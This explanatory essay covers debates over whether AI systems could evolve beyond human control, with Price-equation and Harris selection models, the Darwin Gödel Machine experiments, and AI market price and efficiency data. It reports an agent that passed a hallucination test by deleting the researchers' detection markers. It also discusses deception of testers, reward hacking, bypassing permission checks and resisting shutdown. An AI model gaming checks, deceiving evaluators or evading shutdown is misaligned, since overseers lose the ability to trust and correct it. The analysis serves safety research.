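They also think evolvable AI could become dangerous before it reaches human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that AI systems share resources with people, so one that copied itself efficiently would eventually take resources we need to survive. Capturing resources this way would not require unusual intelligence,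 but it would require that nobody could stop the copying, which may be hard for a simple system to ensure.

One of their objections to the domestication analogy is that too many different people and organisations select AI systems. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, a social media platform might choose versions that hold people's attention, and criminals might choose versions that are good at attacking computers. They think this looks more like ecology than breeding.

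Boudry replies that domestication rarely had a central plan. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dogs, often without meaning to, and their different preferences pulled the breeds in different directions. If someone breeds an AI system to be addictive, Boudry attributes this to a human wish for profit, as with cigarettes, not to blind evolution.

Having many selectors protects us only where their preferences differ. If ten thousand breeders want different coats but all prefer dogs that eat less, coats will vary but the average dog will get smaller. Similarly, companies might want AI systems with very different personalities but all prefer systems that need less supervision. Selection would then consistently favour independence, even though no company was trying to change AI systems as a whole.

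Müller and colleagues also object that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which hardly affected the farmers' control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and our advantage in that ability lets us control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better at chess than any person without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it cannot use its ability against the people who run it. The example shows that greater ability in a narrow task is harmless, which Müller and colleagues could accept.

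The Price equation makes this disagreement more precise. Suppose we score a set of candidate systems on capability, c, and controllability, z, and scale both scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If developers reward both traits, a system's relative fitness might be w = 1 + bc + kz, where b and k are the weights they give to capability and controllability. If the correlation between the two traits is r, the selection term for controllability is:

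**Cov(w, z) = br + k**

Suppose developers select for capability with strength b and for controllability with strength k, and r is the correlation between the two traits. If r is zero or positive, selecting for capability doesn't reduce controllability. If r is −0.3, average controllability falls when b is more than 3.3 times k. Developers could therefore lose some control in each round of selection, even though they always prefer the more controllable of two equally capable systems.

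Developers also have to judge controllability by tests. If the correlation between test scores and real controllability is only 0.5, and the tests don't otherwise track capability, the selection term becomes br + 0.5k. Controllability then falls when b is more than about 1.7 times k. Nobody has established the real values, and r may differ between kinds of systems. Unlike dog breeders, developers can retrain a system before copying it, which could raise the transmission term enough to offset the loss from selection.

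In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) consider the limits of testing a serious problem in themselves. They call the evaluation of complex systems "phenotypic", meaning that developers judge a system by its behaviour and can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a developer who runs 1,000 independent tests has a 99% chance of missing it. Once people use the system a million times a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

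*Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on their work, recommends running evolving systems in isolation until people have tested and understood them, but raises the possibility that a deceptive system could trick its testers. Running more tests helps with random failures, but helps much less if a system behaves differently when it detects a test.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, combines human selection with AI systems that redesign themselves. It starts with one coding agent, which uses a large language model to edit software. In each round, the machine picks an agent from an archive, and that agent rewrites its own code to make a new version. The new version attempts programming problems from the SWE-bench and Polyglot collections. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

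Agents are more likely to become parents if they have high scores or have had few offspring. Low-scoring agents can still have descendants, which helps because, as in Avida, a change that lowers the score may be a step towards a better design. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench problems it attempted, up from 20% for the original. The underlying language model stayed the same.

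Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. In a passage Boudry quotes, they emphasise that the process is open-ended and improves the system's own coding ability as well as its test scores. Each gain could make the next round of changes more effective.

Boudry sees a breeding programme, because Zhang and colleagues chose the tests and none of the agents copied itself outside the experiment.

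Müller and colleagues examine how new variants arise, while Boudry examines who chooses between them. Müller and colleagues argue that an agent that rewrites itself is more evolvable, whereas Boudry and Friederich argue that changes made by an intelligent agent make the process less Darwinian because they are less random than mutations.

Boudry is right about who selects in this experiment, but people may not get what they meant to select. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked the machine to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers relied on to detect such claims. The researchers could discover this because they had kept the code and could inspect it. The result supports the objection that a breeder's tests can reward the wrong behaviour, though it was not an attempt to escape.

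### The exchange in July 2026

Boudry made his case in *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the paper on evolvable AI. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but called the paper's assessment of how close we are to it "overstated".

Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July that uncertainty is no reason to wait. They cited the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They concluded that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

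That goes further than the declaration, which covers only cost-effective measures. A rule against letting AI systems rent their own servers might cost little, while a ban on automated experiments with AI designs could be expensive. We can't use the principle to decide which restrictions are worth their cost.

They also cited the shared "intuition" of Hendrycks and their own team as a reason for alarm. Expert opinion is some evidence, but it can't settle how near the danger is when other experts disagree. The tests they cite, in which AI systems copied themselves, are more concrete evidence. They say this ability did not evolve, but could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

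Müller and colleagues had also warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected in his essay that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had long evolved in bats and other animals, whereas people have controlled the evolution of AI from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood the comparison. They meant that experts already knew how new diseases could pass from animals to humans, and that stricter regulation could have limited those routes. This answers his biological objection, but it makes the comparison a lesson about regulation rather than evidence that AI is about to escape.

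On 10 July, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argued that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless they have a way to measure it. They proposed assessing five properties of the whole system around a model, since an agent may change its prompts, memory and tools while the model stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least four of them:

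| Property | In the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| The system creates new copies or instances by itself | Yes, within the experiment |
| Changes persist in later versions | Yes, in the agents' code |
| Something produces variation | Yes, the agents' code is rewritten each round |
| Some variants do better than others | Yes, on tests that people chose |
| The system has access to the outside world | Limited, because the agents ran in isolation |

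Rana and Singh also want developers to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and model versions. They would make release depend on conditions such as no unsupervised self-deployment, and on shutdown tests in unfamiliar circumstances. Ancestry records would let researchers measure inheritance directly, which the Price equation requires.

Despite their paper's title, Rana and Singh mostly offer a checklist and a set of prohibitions, and they don't say how much of each property would be dangerous. A closed experiment can score highly on the checklist while people remain firmly in control, so regulators would still need to decide how to weigh outside access against the other properties.

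### Do AI systems have to survive?

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about nanotechnology and AI, objects to treating AI training as natural selection. He argues that training selects parameters and procedures, not whole systems that have to survive. Evolution shapes all of an animal's abilities around survival and reproduction, because an animal that digests food perfectly but can't escape predators leaves no offspring. Training a translation model adjusts its parameters to reduce its translation errors, and the model never has to find its own electricity or avoid being deleted.

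This is a good reason not to expect an animal's instincts in a system trained on a narrow task. It is less reassuring for agents that carry out long tasks, because an agent can't finish a task after someone switches it off. If developers reward it for finishing, training could favour avoiding shutdown. Drexler's point also concerns training, while Hendrycks is mainly worried about which finished systems people copy and keep.

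In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, made a different objection to loose talk of evolution. He argued that complex adaptations require more than competition and reproduction. The population also needs faithful inheritance and a link between a trait and reproduction, and both must persist over many generations.

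Companies compete, and some create new companies, but the new ones don't resemble their parents closely enough for selection to keep building on an earlier success. If each generation keeps half of what made its parent distinctive, only about 6% remains after four generations. DNA preserves genes for far longer, which gives selection time to work. By a standard estimate, a gene that gives a 3% advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and a complex adaptation may need many such genes, one after another.

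AI systems fall somewhere in between. An exact copy of a model's weights introduces no variation. A successor trained from scratch inherits methods and data but may have different strengths and faults. Fine-tuned models inherit more, but many of their family trees are short, as with IBM's Granite. Blind selection has therefore probably not had time to produce anything as elaborate as an animal's survival instinct in today's AI systems.

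Yudkowsky's objection is weaker when a useful trait already exists. In the Price equation example, a 10% advantage let a variant take over within a few dozen rounds. If training happened to produce a model that users found hard to give up, competition could spread that trait quickly without having to build it first. The Darwin Gödel Machine also made large gains in only 80 rounds, because a language model proposed the changes.

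### Facts and words

Boudry and Friederich say that whether breeding counts as natural selection is a question about words. Much of the argument about selfishness is too, since neither side disputes what happened to the plants and animals in their examples. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose or cannabis for more THC, the chemical that produces its high. Boudry thinks this is like saying that poodles' genes manipulate us into liking fluffy dogs.

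"Domestication" is also hard to define. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) find in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. They propose calling a population domestic if it can't sustain itself outside an environment created by humans. A program that copied itself without permission across rented servers would still be domestic by that definition, because it would depend on data centres that people maintain. It would be feral by Boudry and Friederich's definition, but neither label shows how much damage it could do.

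The disagreement about whether capability makes AI systems harder to control is factual. Researchers could compare systems of different ability that developers had trained equally hard to accept correction. Two other questions are also factual: how often testing misses dangerous behaviour, and whether companies under competitive pressure let AI systems decide what to copy. We can't settle these questions by looking at dogs and cattle, because breeders never made them cleverer than people.

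There is more agreement about the present. AI development is closer to breeding because people still decide which major models to train, release and withdraw. Müller and colleagues say only that evolvable AI may emerge soon. However, domestication is not always permanent. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domesticated species have often gone feral, even though domestication can leave them poorly suited to the wild.

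## What happens to fitness when AI systems design their successors?

Hendrycks made his case without a mathematical model, which the economist Tyler Cowen criticised in April 2023. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, hadn't used one. Cowen wanted a model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and that they can use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results so that it gains by doing what its employer wants. On the podcast EconTalk, he also asked for a mathematical model of the whole existential risk from AI, according to *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*.

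In April 2026, Harris published a model of roughly this kind, in which AI programs design their successors and people decide how much compute each program's successors get. It covers Cowen's point about pleasing people but not his point about contracts. It also leaves out competition between AI systems and humans, so we can't use it to judge whether selection favours one over the other. Harris uses it to work out whether the programs get fitter over time, and what happens to people if they do.

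### A tree of programs

Harris starts with a single program that designs successors, which design their own successors, and so on without end. This produces an infinite tree in which each successor has one parent.

The fitness fₙ of program n is the factor by which its compute grows when people allot compute to its successors. A matrix (a table of numbers) called Q records how each program divides that compute among the successors it designs, so each program's shares add up to 1. If y(t) lists the size of every program's population after t rounds, and F is a matrix holding the fitness values, then:

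**y(t + 1) = QF y(t)**

F multiplies each population by its fitness, and Q divides the result among the successors. For example, if the first program has a fitness of 2 and makes 75% of its successors A and 25% B, one unit of it becomes 1.5 units of A and 0.5 of B. If A then has a fitness of 1 and B a fitness of 4, A leaves 1.5 units of successors and B leaves 2. The total has grown from 2 to 3.5, a factor of 1.75, which is also the population's average fitness. Harris proves that the two are always equal. If compute is limited, we can scale every population down by the same factor without changing any program's share.

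Mutations in DNA are random, and a later mutation can roughly undo an earlier one. Biologists therefore often model a population as wandering in small steps through a fixed set of possible genomes. In Harris's tree, a successor can differ from its parent in any way, and the branches never rejoin.

Even with random mutation, a lineage's success depends on its offspring's fitness as well as its own. Harris gives a formula for a population clustered around a fitness peak, with mutation scattering the offspring down the slopes. A population on a narrow peak of height 12 could grow by a factor of only 6 because many offspring land low down, while one on a broad peak of height 10 could grow by a factor of 6.7. (These figures assume two traits, a mutation variance of 1 and peaks with variances of 2 and 6.) The population on the lower peak therefore wins, an effect biologists call "survival of the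 flattest".

### Why fitness can fall

In the Price equation, selection by itself never lowers average fitness, but differences between parents and offspring can. For example, in a tree with a single line, each program designs exactly one successor, so selection has no effect. If every successor is half as fit as its parent, average fitness halves every round.

Harris's own single-line tree alternates between stretches at fitness 1 and stretches at fitness 2, each far longer than all the earlier ones combined. Fitness keeps dropping back to 1, and even its long-run average never settles. If the stretches last 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 rounds, the geometric mean growth factor is 1.91 after four stretches and 1.003 after five.

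In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding agent, the researchers kept no archive, so every working successor replaced its parent and the result was close to a single-line tree. Rong He (2026) analysed the logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* and found that the best score in 80 rounds was 23.3%, compared with 20% for the original agent and 50% with an archive. A typical change repaired about seven of 58 test problems and broke about six others.

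The same logs raise doubts about Harris's expectation that AI self-design will be "strongly directed". Before most changes, a language model read the record of one randomly chosen problem that the agent had failed. If the changes were aimed at that problem, they should have fixed it more often than the agent's other failures. Of 145 changes, 12 fixed the chosen problem, compared with about 16 expected by chance. Rong He also simulated changes that neither helped nor harmed on average. Selection among them produced a median best score of 51%, almost exactly the real machine's score.

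That looks a lot like random mutation. But the machine's designers had told the language model to propose general improvements, and the model was OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long surpassed. In a separate experiment, showing the small model Qwen3-4B the relevant failure, instead of a similar one, raised its repair rate by 20 percentage points. Another small model, Phi-4-mini, gained 7 points, which could have been chance. Harris's equations hold whether the designer is clumsy or skilful, because Q can describe both.

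### The lineage exponent

If a program's successors can be much better or worse than it is, its own fitness is a poor guide to how many descendants it will eventually have. Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent, the factor by which a program's descendants multiply per round in the long run. If one copy of program n has Zₙ(s) descendants after s rounds, the exponent is:

**gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞**

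In a hypothetical example, two lines of AI systems each begin with one copy. Line A has a constant fitness of 2. Line B's fitness starts at 1 and rises by 50% each round until it levels off at 3.375.

| Round | Fitness of A | Copies of A after the round | Fitness of B | Copies of B after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 3.375 | 11.4 |
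| 5 | 2 | 32 | 3.375 | 38.4 |

After two rounds B is the fitter line but makes up only 27% of the population, so a developer who then kept only the more common line would delete it. B overtakes A in the fifth round and makes up 94% of the population after ten. B's exponent is 3.375 and A's is 2, because B's slow start stops mattering in the long run.

The exponent can fall from a program to its descendants but never rise, because a program's exponent already accounts for its best line of descendants. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two successors, one fitter and one less fit. The first program has a fitness of 1, its successors differ from it by ½, theirs differ from them by ¼, and so on, so a line that always improves approaches 2. If a successor is less fit than its parent, its descendants can never exceed that parent's fitness, because their gains can add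 up to no more than the initial loss. Every line except the one that always improves shrinks to a negligible share.

Similarly, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a real coding agent's own test score was only weakly related to how well its descendants did. They instead scored each agent by pooling its results with those of its descendants. If an agent passes 5 tests out of 10 but its descendants pass only 10 out of 40, the pooled score is 30%. An agent that passes 4 out of 10, with descendants that pass 26 out of 40, gets 60% and is the better one to build on. Choosing agents this way produced better results than earlier methods and used less computing time. Unlike Harris's exponent, which measures how many descendants there are, the pooled score measures how capable they are.

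How well a system designs successors may also depend on the model it runs on. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes STOP, a system that improves its own method of improving programs. The improved method helped when STOP ran on GPT-4, but not when it ran on the weaker models GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

*An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* reports that short-term fitness largely, but not entirely, predicted which strains did well in the end. Selection can favour the ability to adapt. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues forced bacteria to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated very easily, which let the lineage switch quickly.

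### Locked copies

Harris's main theorem gives conditions under which fitness will rise after all. The first, called η-locking, is that at least a fixed share η of every program's successors are locked copies of it, which have the same fitness and only ever make more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches f*, the highest fitness that any line in the tree reaches or approaches, and almost every program ends up close to f*.

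For example, if η is 5% and f* is 2, unlocked programs lose at least 5% of their successors to locked lines every round, so the unlocked population can't keep growing by more than a factor of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 per round. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 loses no successors, so it eventually outnumbers the whole unlocked population. If redesign later produces a program with a fitness of 1.99, its locked copies will outgrow the 1.95 line.

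The locked copies eventually make up nearly the whole population, so most programs stop redesigning themselves, even though redesign produced their high fitness. The theorem also gives no timetable, and f* is only the highest fitness reachable from one particular starting program. A different one might lead to much higher fitness.

Ordinary copying isn't enough to stop average fitness from going up and down forever. This can happen under η-preservation, a weaker condition that Harris considers, where at least a share η of each program's successors are as fit as the program itself but free to redesign themselves. The theorem then guarantees only that the long-run growth factor is at least ηf*. In this example ηf* is 0.1, which would let the population shrink by 90% a round.

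Locking also works less well when fitness has no upper limit. A new program might be so much fitter than everything before it that its successors vastly outnumber all the existing locked copies. If 5% of those successors are locked copies, a tiny fraction are fitter still and the rest are useless, nearly 95% of the population can have zero fitness at any time while the average keeps rising rapidly.

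The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive loosely resembles locking, because it keeps old agents available after a bad change. Unlike locked copies, archived agents don't multiply on their own. Comparing runs with and without an archive supports the idea that keeping old versions helps, but it doesn't test the theorem.

### Usefulness and deception

The theorem is about compute, and a program that attracts a lot of compute may not be useful to people. Harris shows that if average usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and has upper and lower limits, it settles at whatever level goes with the highest fitness, whether that level is good or bad.

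Without a lower limit, even this can fail. If ordinary programs are each worth 1 unit to us but one in a million does 10 million units of harm, the average value is about −9 units. Making the harmful programs ten times rarer wouldn't help if each did a hundred times as much harm. Refusing compute to a harmful program's successors doesn't undo the harm it has already done. So almost the whole population can become fit while a shrinking minority still does enough harm to outweigh the good done by the rest.

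Harris's result on deception concerns programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from fooling the people who evaluate them. Harris assumes that programs inherit and redesign the two parts independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, selection then pushes both parts to their maximum. For example, if ability can contribute up to 3 and deception up to 1, fitness reaches its limit of 4 only when ability contributes 3 and deception contributes 1.

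In that example, an able and honest program has a fitness of 3, and an equally able deceptive one has 4. If each starts with half the population, the deceptive one makes up about 95% after ten rounds. A less able program that gets 2 from ability and 1 from deception would do as well as the honest one, and an evaluator looking only at results couldn't tell the two apart.

The result depends on deception increasing a program's fitness. If people detect deception in a fraction p of cases and withdraw all compute from the programs they catch, the deceptive program's average fitness is 4(1 − p), which is below 3 once p exceeds 25%. This is close to Cowen's idea of contracts, but a contract works on an agent that cares about its reward, while selection would remove deceptive programs whether or not they cared about compute. Selection would also favour deception that is harder to detect.

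### Can objective tests help?

Harris suggests using automated tests, such as benchmarks, instead of human judgement to allot compute. This could remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators. Harris accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests (reward hacking), but argues that this would not specifically promote deception of people.

But the same mathematics applies to reward hacking. If part of fitness comes from fooling a test rather than fooling people, selection maximises that instead. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the researchers' markers is an example.

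Reward hacking may also spread beyond tests. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, cite experiments in which models that learned to exploit their rewards went on to misbehave more broadly. They also warn that a biased test can keep favouring unsafe changes even if nobody alters it. For example, a coding agent might get around a permission check, score highly for finishing its task and store the trick as a skill for later versions. Gong and colleagues propose making security checks part of the selection process, so that such changes are rejected. That seems better than relying on an objective test alone, since an objective test can still measure the wrong thing, but the checks would also need to be hard to exploit.

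### What the model leaves out

Harris's conclusions about fitness depend on people controlling compute. If programs could buy or steal it, the equation would still work, but better tests would have less influence on which programs spread.

Each program in Harris's model also has a fixed fitness, whatever its rivals do. The model leaves out communication, coalitions and strategy, so programs can't cooperate to fool an evaluator or sabotage a competitor. If a program's fitness fell as it became more common, as it might in a crowded market, the theorem wouldn't guarantee that one level of fitness takes over.

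Programs in the tree can't combine code from different lines or adjust their designs to the current population, but some real systems are already less restricted. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes coding agents that draw on evidence from several lineages when they modify themselves. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agent that proposes changes can see the whole archive of earlier agents and their test results. Methods from a line that would die out in Harris's model could therefore survive in a more successful line that had borrowed them.

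### If price or energy decides

The theorem does not require compute to go to the most capable programs. Suppose a large model solves 90 problems using 9 units of energy and a small one solves 60 using 2. If people allot compute by the number of problems solved, the large model is 1.5 times as fit. If they allot it by problems solved per unit of energy, the small model is three times as fit. If they also require a model to solve at least 80 problems, the small model gets no compute and the large one is fitter again.

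Intelligence could still spread under an energy rule if smarter programs designed more efficient successors, since their lineage exponents would be higher. But once few improvements were left to find, the ability to design successors would mostly waste energy. A successor without that ability could answer the same questions with less energy, and locked copies of it would take over, as the stripped-down RNA did in Spiegelman's test tubes.

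An energy rule would not remove the reward for deception either. An electricity meter is harder to fool than a person, but somebody or something still has to judge how much of the output is useful. A program that made its answers look 20% more useful without using more energy would appear 20% more efficient. Prices also have a weakness, because a company with enough money can sell below cost. Its programs could then gain compute through the company's resources, even if they were no more intelligent or efficient than their rivals.

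## Does the AI market now reward capability, low prices or energy efficiency?

Harris's equations work with any rule for sharing out compute. In the AI market, buyers set the rule by choosing which models to pay for, and economists have begun to study those choices. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. If a model's share of all tokens grows, its owner generally has to run more copies of it, so token counts are a rough guide to which models are spreading.

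### The falling price of a given ability

The same ability costs much less each year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, took well-known models' scores on six benchmarks and looked for the cheapest model that could match each score at later dates. The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. In March 2023, for example, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12, about 300 times less. Prices fell fastest in the last year of Epoch's data, which end in early 2025, and Epoch wasn't sure the fastest falls would last.

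The price of a token can be misleading, because newer "reasoning" models write out long workings before they answer. If a model's tokens are half the price but it uses four times as many, each task costs twice as much. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore estimated what it cost to run a whole benchmark on each model. They multiplied the tokens it used by the lowest price on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted this equation:

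**log(price of a run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time in years**

The logit of a score s is log(s/(1 − s)), which accounts for a point being harder to gain near 100% than near 50%. The number c measures how the price of a fixed score changes over time. For GPQA Diamond, c is about −1.67, so the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
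|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Practice papers for AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A factor below 1 would mean the price had risen. The software estimate is based on only 13 price records, so it is consistent with no progress. The table also covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among all models in the data, prices fell more slowly, by factors of 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

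These falls are much smaller than most of those Epoch found. Gundlach and colleagues counted every token and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch. Their data also started a year later, so they may have missed some unusually large early price cuts.

Prices fell partly because models became cheaper to run. Anyone can run an open model, whose weights are public, so its price should stay close to its running cost. On GPQA Diamond, open models became 4.6 times cheaper a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves about 3.2 for better algorithms. The difference between 4.6 and 5.3 is a further factor of about 1.2, which may come from companies accepting smaller profits. On the mathematics benchmark, this last factor was 2.5.

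Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gives competition a larger role. He found a break in the price trend in May 2024, and argues that technology drove price cuts before it and competition drove them afterwards. A statistical break can show that the trend changed, but not why. Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimates cover almost exactly the period after the break, attribute more of the fall to algorithms than to competition. The cause matters for selection because a new model can inherit a more efficient design, whereas a price cut lasts only as long as the seller wants.

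### The rising cost of the lead

The cost of reaching a fixed score was falling, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models improved only about half as fast when the rising cost of a run is taken into account. Spending mattered less in mathematics, where a run costing $0.10 reached roughly the score that had cost $1.00 three months earlier.

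Leads are also short. Seven models in the data held the GPQA Diamond record over about 20 months, so each record lasted about three months on average. Prices then fell fastest for the abilities that had most recently been rare. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with a factor of 1.7 in the lowest band.

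A developer therefore has little time to profit from a lead. Du found that a model that costs ten times as much to train is priced only about 2.7 times as high per token. To bring in ten times the revenue, its developer would have to sell about 3.7 times as many tokens.

### What buyers choose

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines what businesses buy, using data from two sellers of access to AI models. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Microsoft Azure is a cloud service that supplied figures on use by firms. One of the researchers worked at Amazon and two at Microsoft. The study leaves out people who use ChatGPT or similar products directly, usually for free or for a monthly fee.

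This market replaces models quickly. The number of models on sale rose from 253 to 651 during 2025, and the most used model typically kept its position for a few months. The ten leading models in December had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier.

Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet they consistently handled less than 30% of tokens. If buyers had cared only about scores and prices, nearly all of them would have switched to open models. They may have valued reliability or speed, or found that closed models did better on real work than the benchmarks suggested.

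In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly in the year to November 2025. The researchers all worked for OpenRouter or the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They put the open models' share at about a third by late 2025, while Demirer and colleagues found that it had fallen since August. Both groups found that closed models kept most of the market.

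Buyers paid for quality in some kinds of work. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the most heavily used models, cost about $2 per million tokens after discounts for repeated text. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, also very popular, cost about $0.15. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. At least 90% of tokens went to models well below the frontier.

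Aubakirova and colleagues concluded that demand for AI models responds weakly to price. They found that a model with a 10% lower price had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This is a price elasticity of about 0.06, meaning about 0.06% more use for a 1% lower price.

That conclusion is too strong because it is based on comparing different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better. Suppose a strong model at $2 and a weak one at $0.20 each handle a billion tokens a day. Price seems to make no difference to usage, but if the owner of the strong model cut its price to $0.20, most of the weak model's users might switch to it.

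Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that sell access to the same model, so the model's quality stayed the same when a company changed its price from day to day. They estimated an elasticity just above one, meaning a 10% price cut raised use by slightly more than 10%. But a buyer who moves to a cheaper seller of the same model hasn't changed models, so the result shows that buyers respond to price but doesn't show how many would give up a capable model for a cheaper, weaker one.

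Buyers seem to use falling prices mainly to get better models, and many firms choose a better model for what last year's cost. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant while the price of a given level of ability fell sharply. In a later version of the study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again put that fall at about a thousandfold. According to a passage from that version quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the token-weighted median intelligence score of models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

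Habit can also protect a model from cheaper rivals. More than half of the firms in Demirer and colleagues' data used a single model in any given month. Most firms that used several still gave one of them over 90% of their work.

Aubakirova and colleagues believe the first model to solve a difficult problem gains especially loyal users, which they call the "Glass Slipper" effect. About 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, while people who started later left faster. If the researchers are right, a three-month lead could bring in more than three months of sales. But people who try a model as soon as it appears may be more committed users anyway, and five months is a short time over which to measure loyalty.

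### What developers copy

Buyers decide which models run, but whether a model has descendants often depends on other developers building on it. Laufer and colleagues used developers' labels and descriptions to trace how models on Hugging Face changed from parent to child.

When licences changed, they mostly became more permissive. Among about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models, 15% had different licences, and 84% of the changes fitted a single order that ran broadly from restrictive to open. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids some uses and requires developers to pass the terms on. Developers most often replaced it with the Apache or MIT licence, which have no such restrictions. The switch may sometimes have broken the original terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the demand for openness outweighed the fear of legal action.

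A derived model's description was on average about half as long as its parent's, a loss of about 5,000 characters, and about 30% of derived models had text labelled as automatically generated. In 23% of cases the model's task also changed, often from general processing of text or sound to generation or classification. Like the drift towards English, these changes belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, so they aren't evidence of selection by themselves.

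The labels don't record how capable or efficient a model is, but the family trees offer some evidence about efficiency. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with less precision (quantisation) so that it runs on cheaper hardware. None of the 13 compressed children of IBM's Granite had descendants, while the two children that did were both fine-tuned. Laufer and colleagues say that compressed models in general are far less likely to have descendants. Compression may still help a model spread to thousands of laptops, but developers building something new usually start from a version that hasn't lost precision.

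### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured efficiency more directly, dividing a model's share of satisfactory answers by the average power the chip used. They gave about a million questions to models small enough to run on a laptop or workstation. A chat answer counted as satisfactory if an AI judge rated it at least as good as one from a much larger model.

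| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and chip | Mixtral 8x7B on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max |
| Satisfactory answers | 23.2% | 71.3% |
| Average power (calculated from their results) | About 293 watts | About 171 watts |
| Share of satisfactory answers per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00418 |

The ratio of satisfactory answers to power used rose 5.3-fold, because the models gave 3.1 times as many satisfactory answers and newer hardware cut power use by a factor of about 1.7. Part of the hardware gain took more than two years, as Nvidia's data sheet for the older chip dates from March 2019.

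A watt measures how fast a chip uses energy, so this ratio leaves out how long an answer takes. A chip that runs at 100 watts for ten seconds uses 1,000 joules, while one that runs at 200 watts for two seconds uses 400. If both answers are right, the first chip does better per watt, but the second is more energy-efficient. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also calculated satisfactory answers per joule, which rose 18-fold, with about a threefold gain from models and a sixfold gain from hardware. Both measures cover only the chip, and leave out cooling and the rest of the computer.

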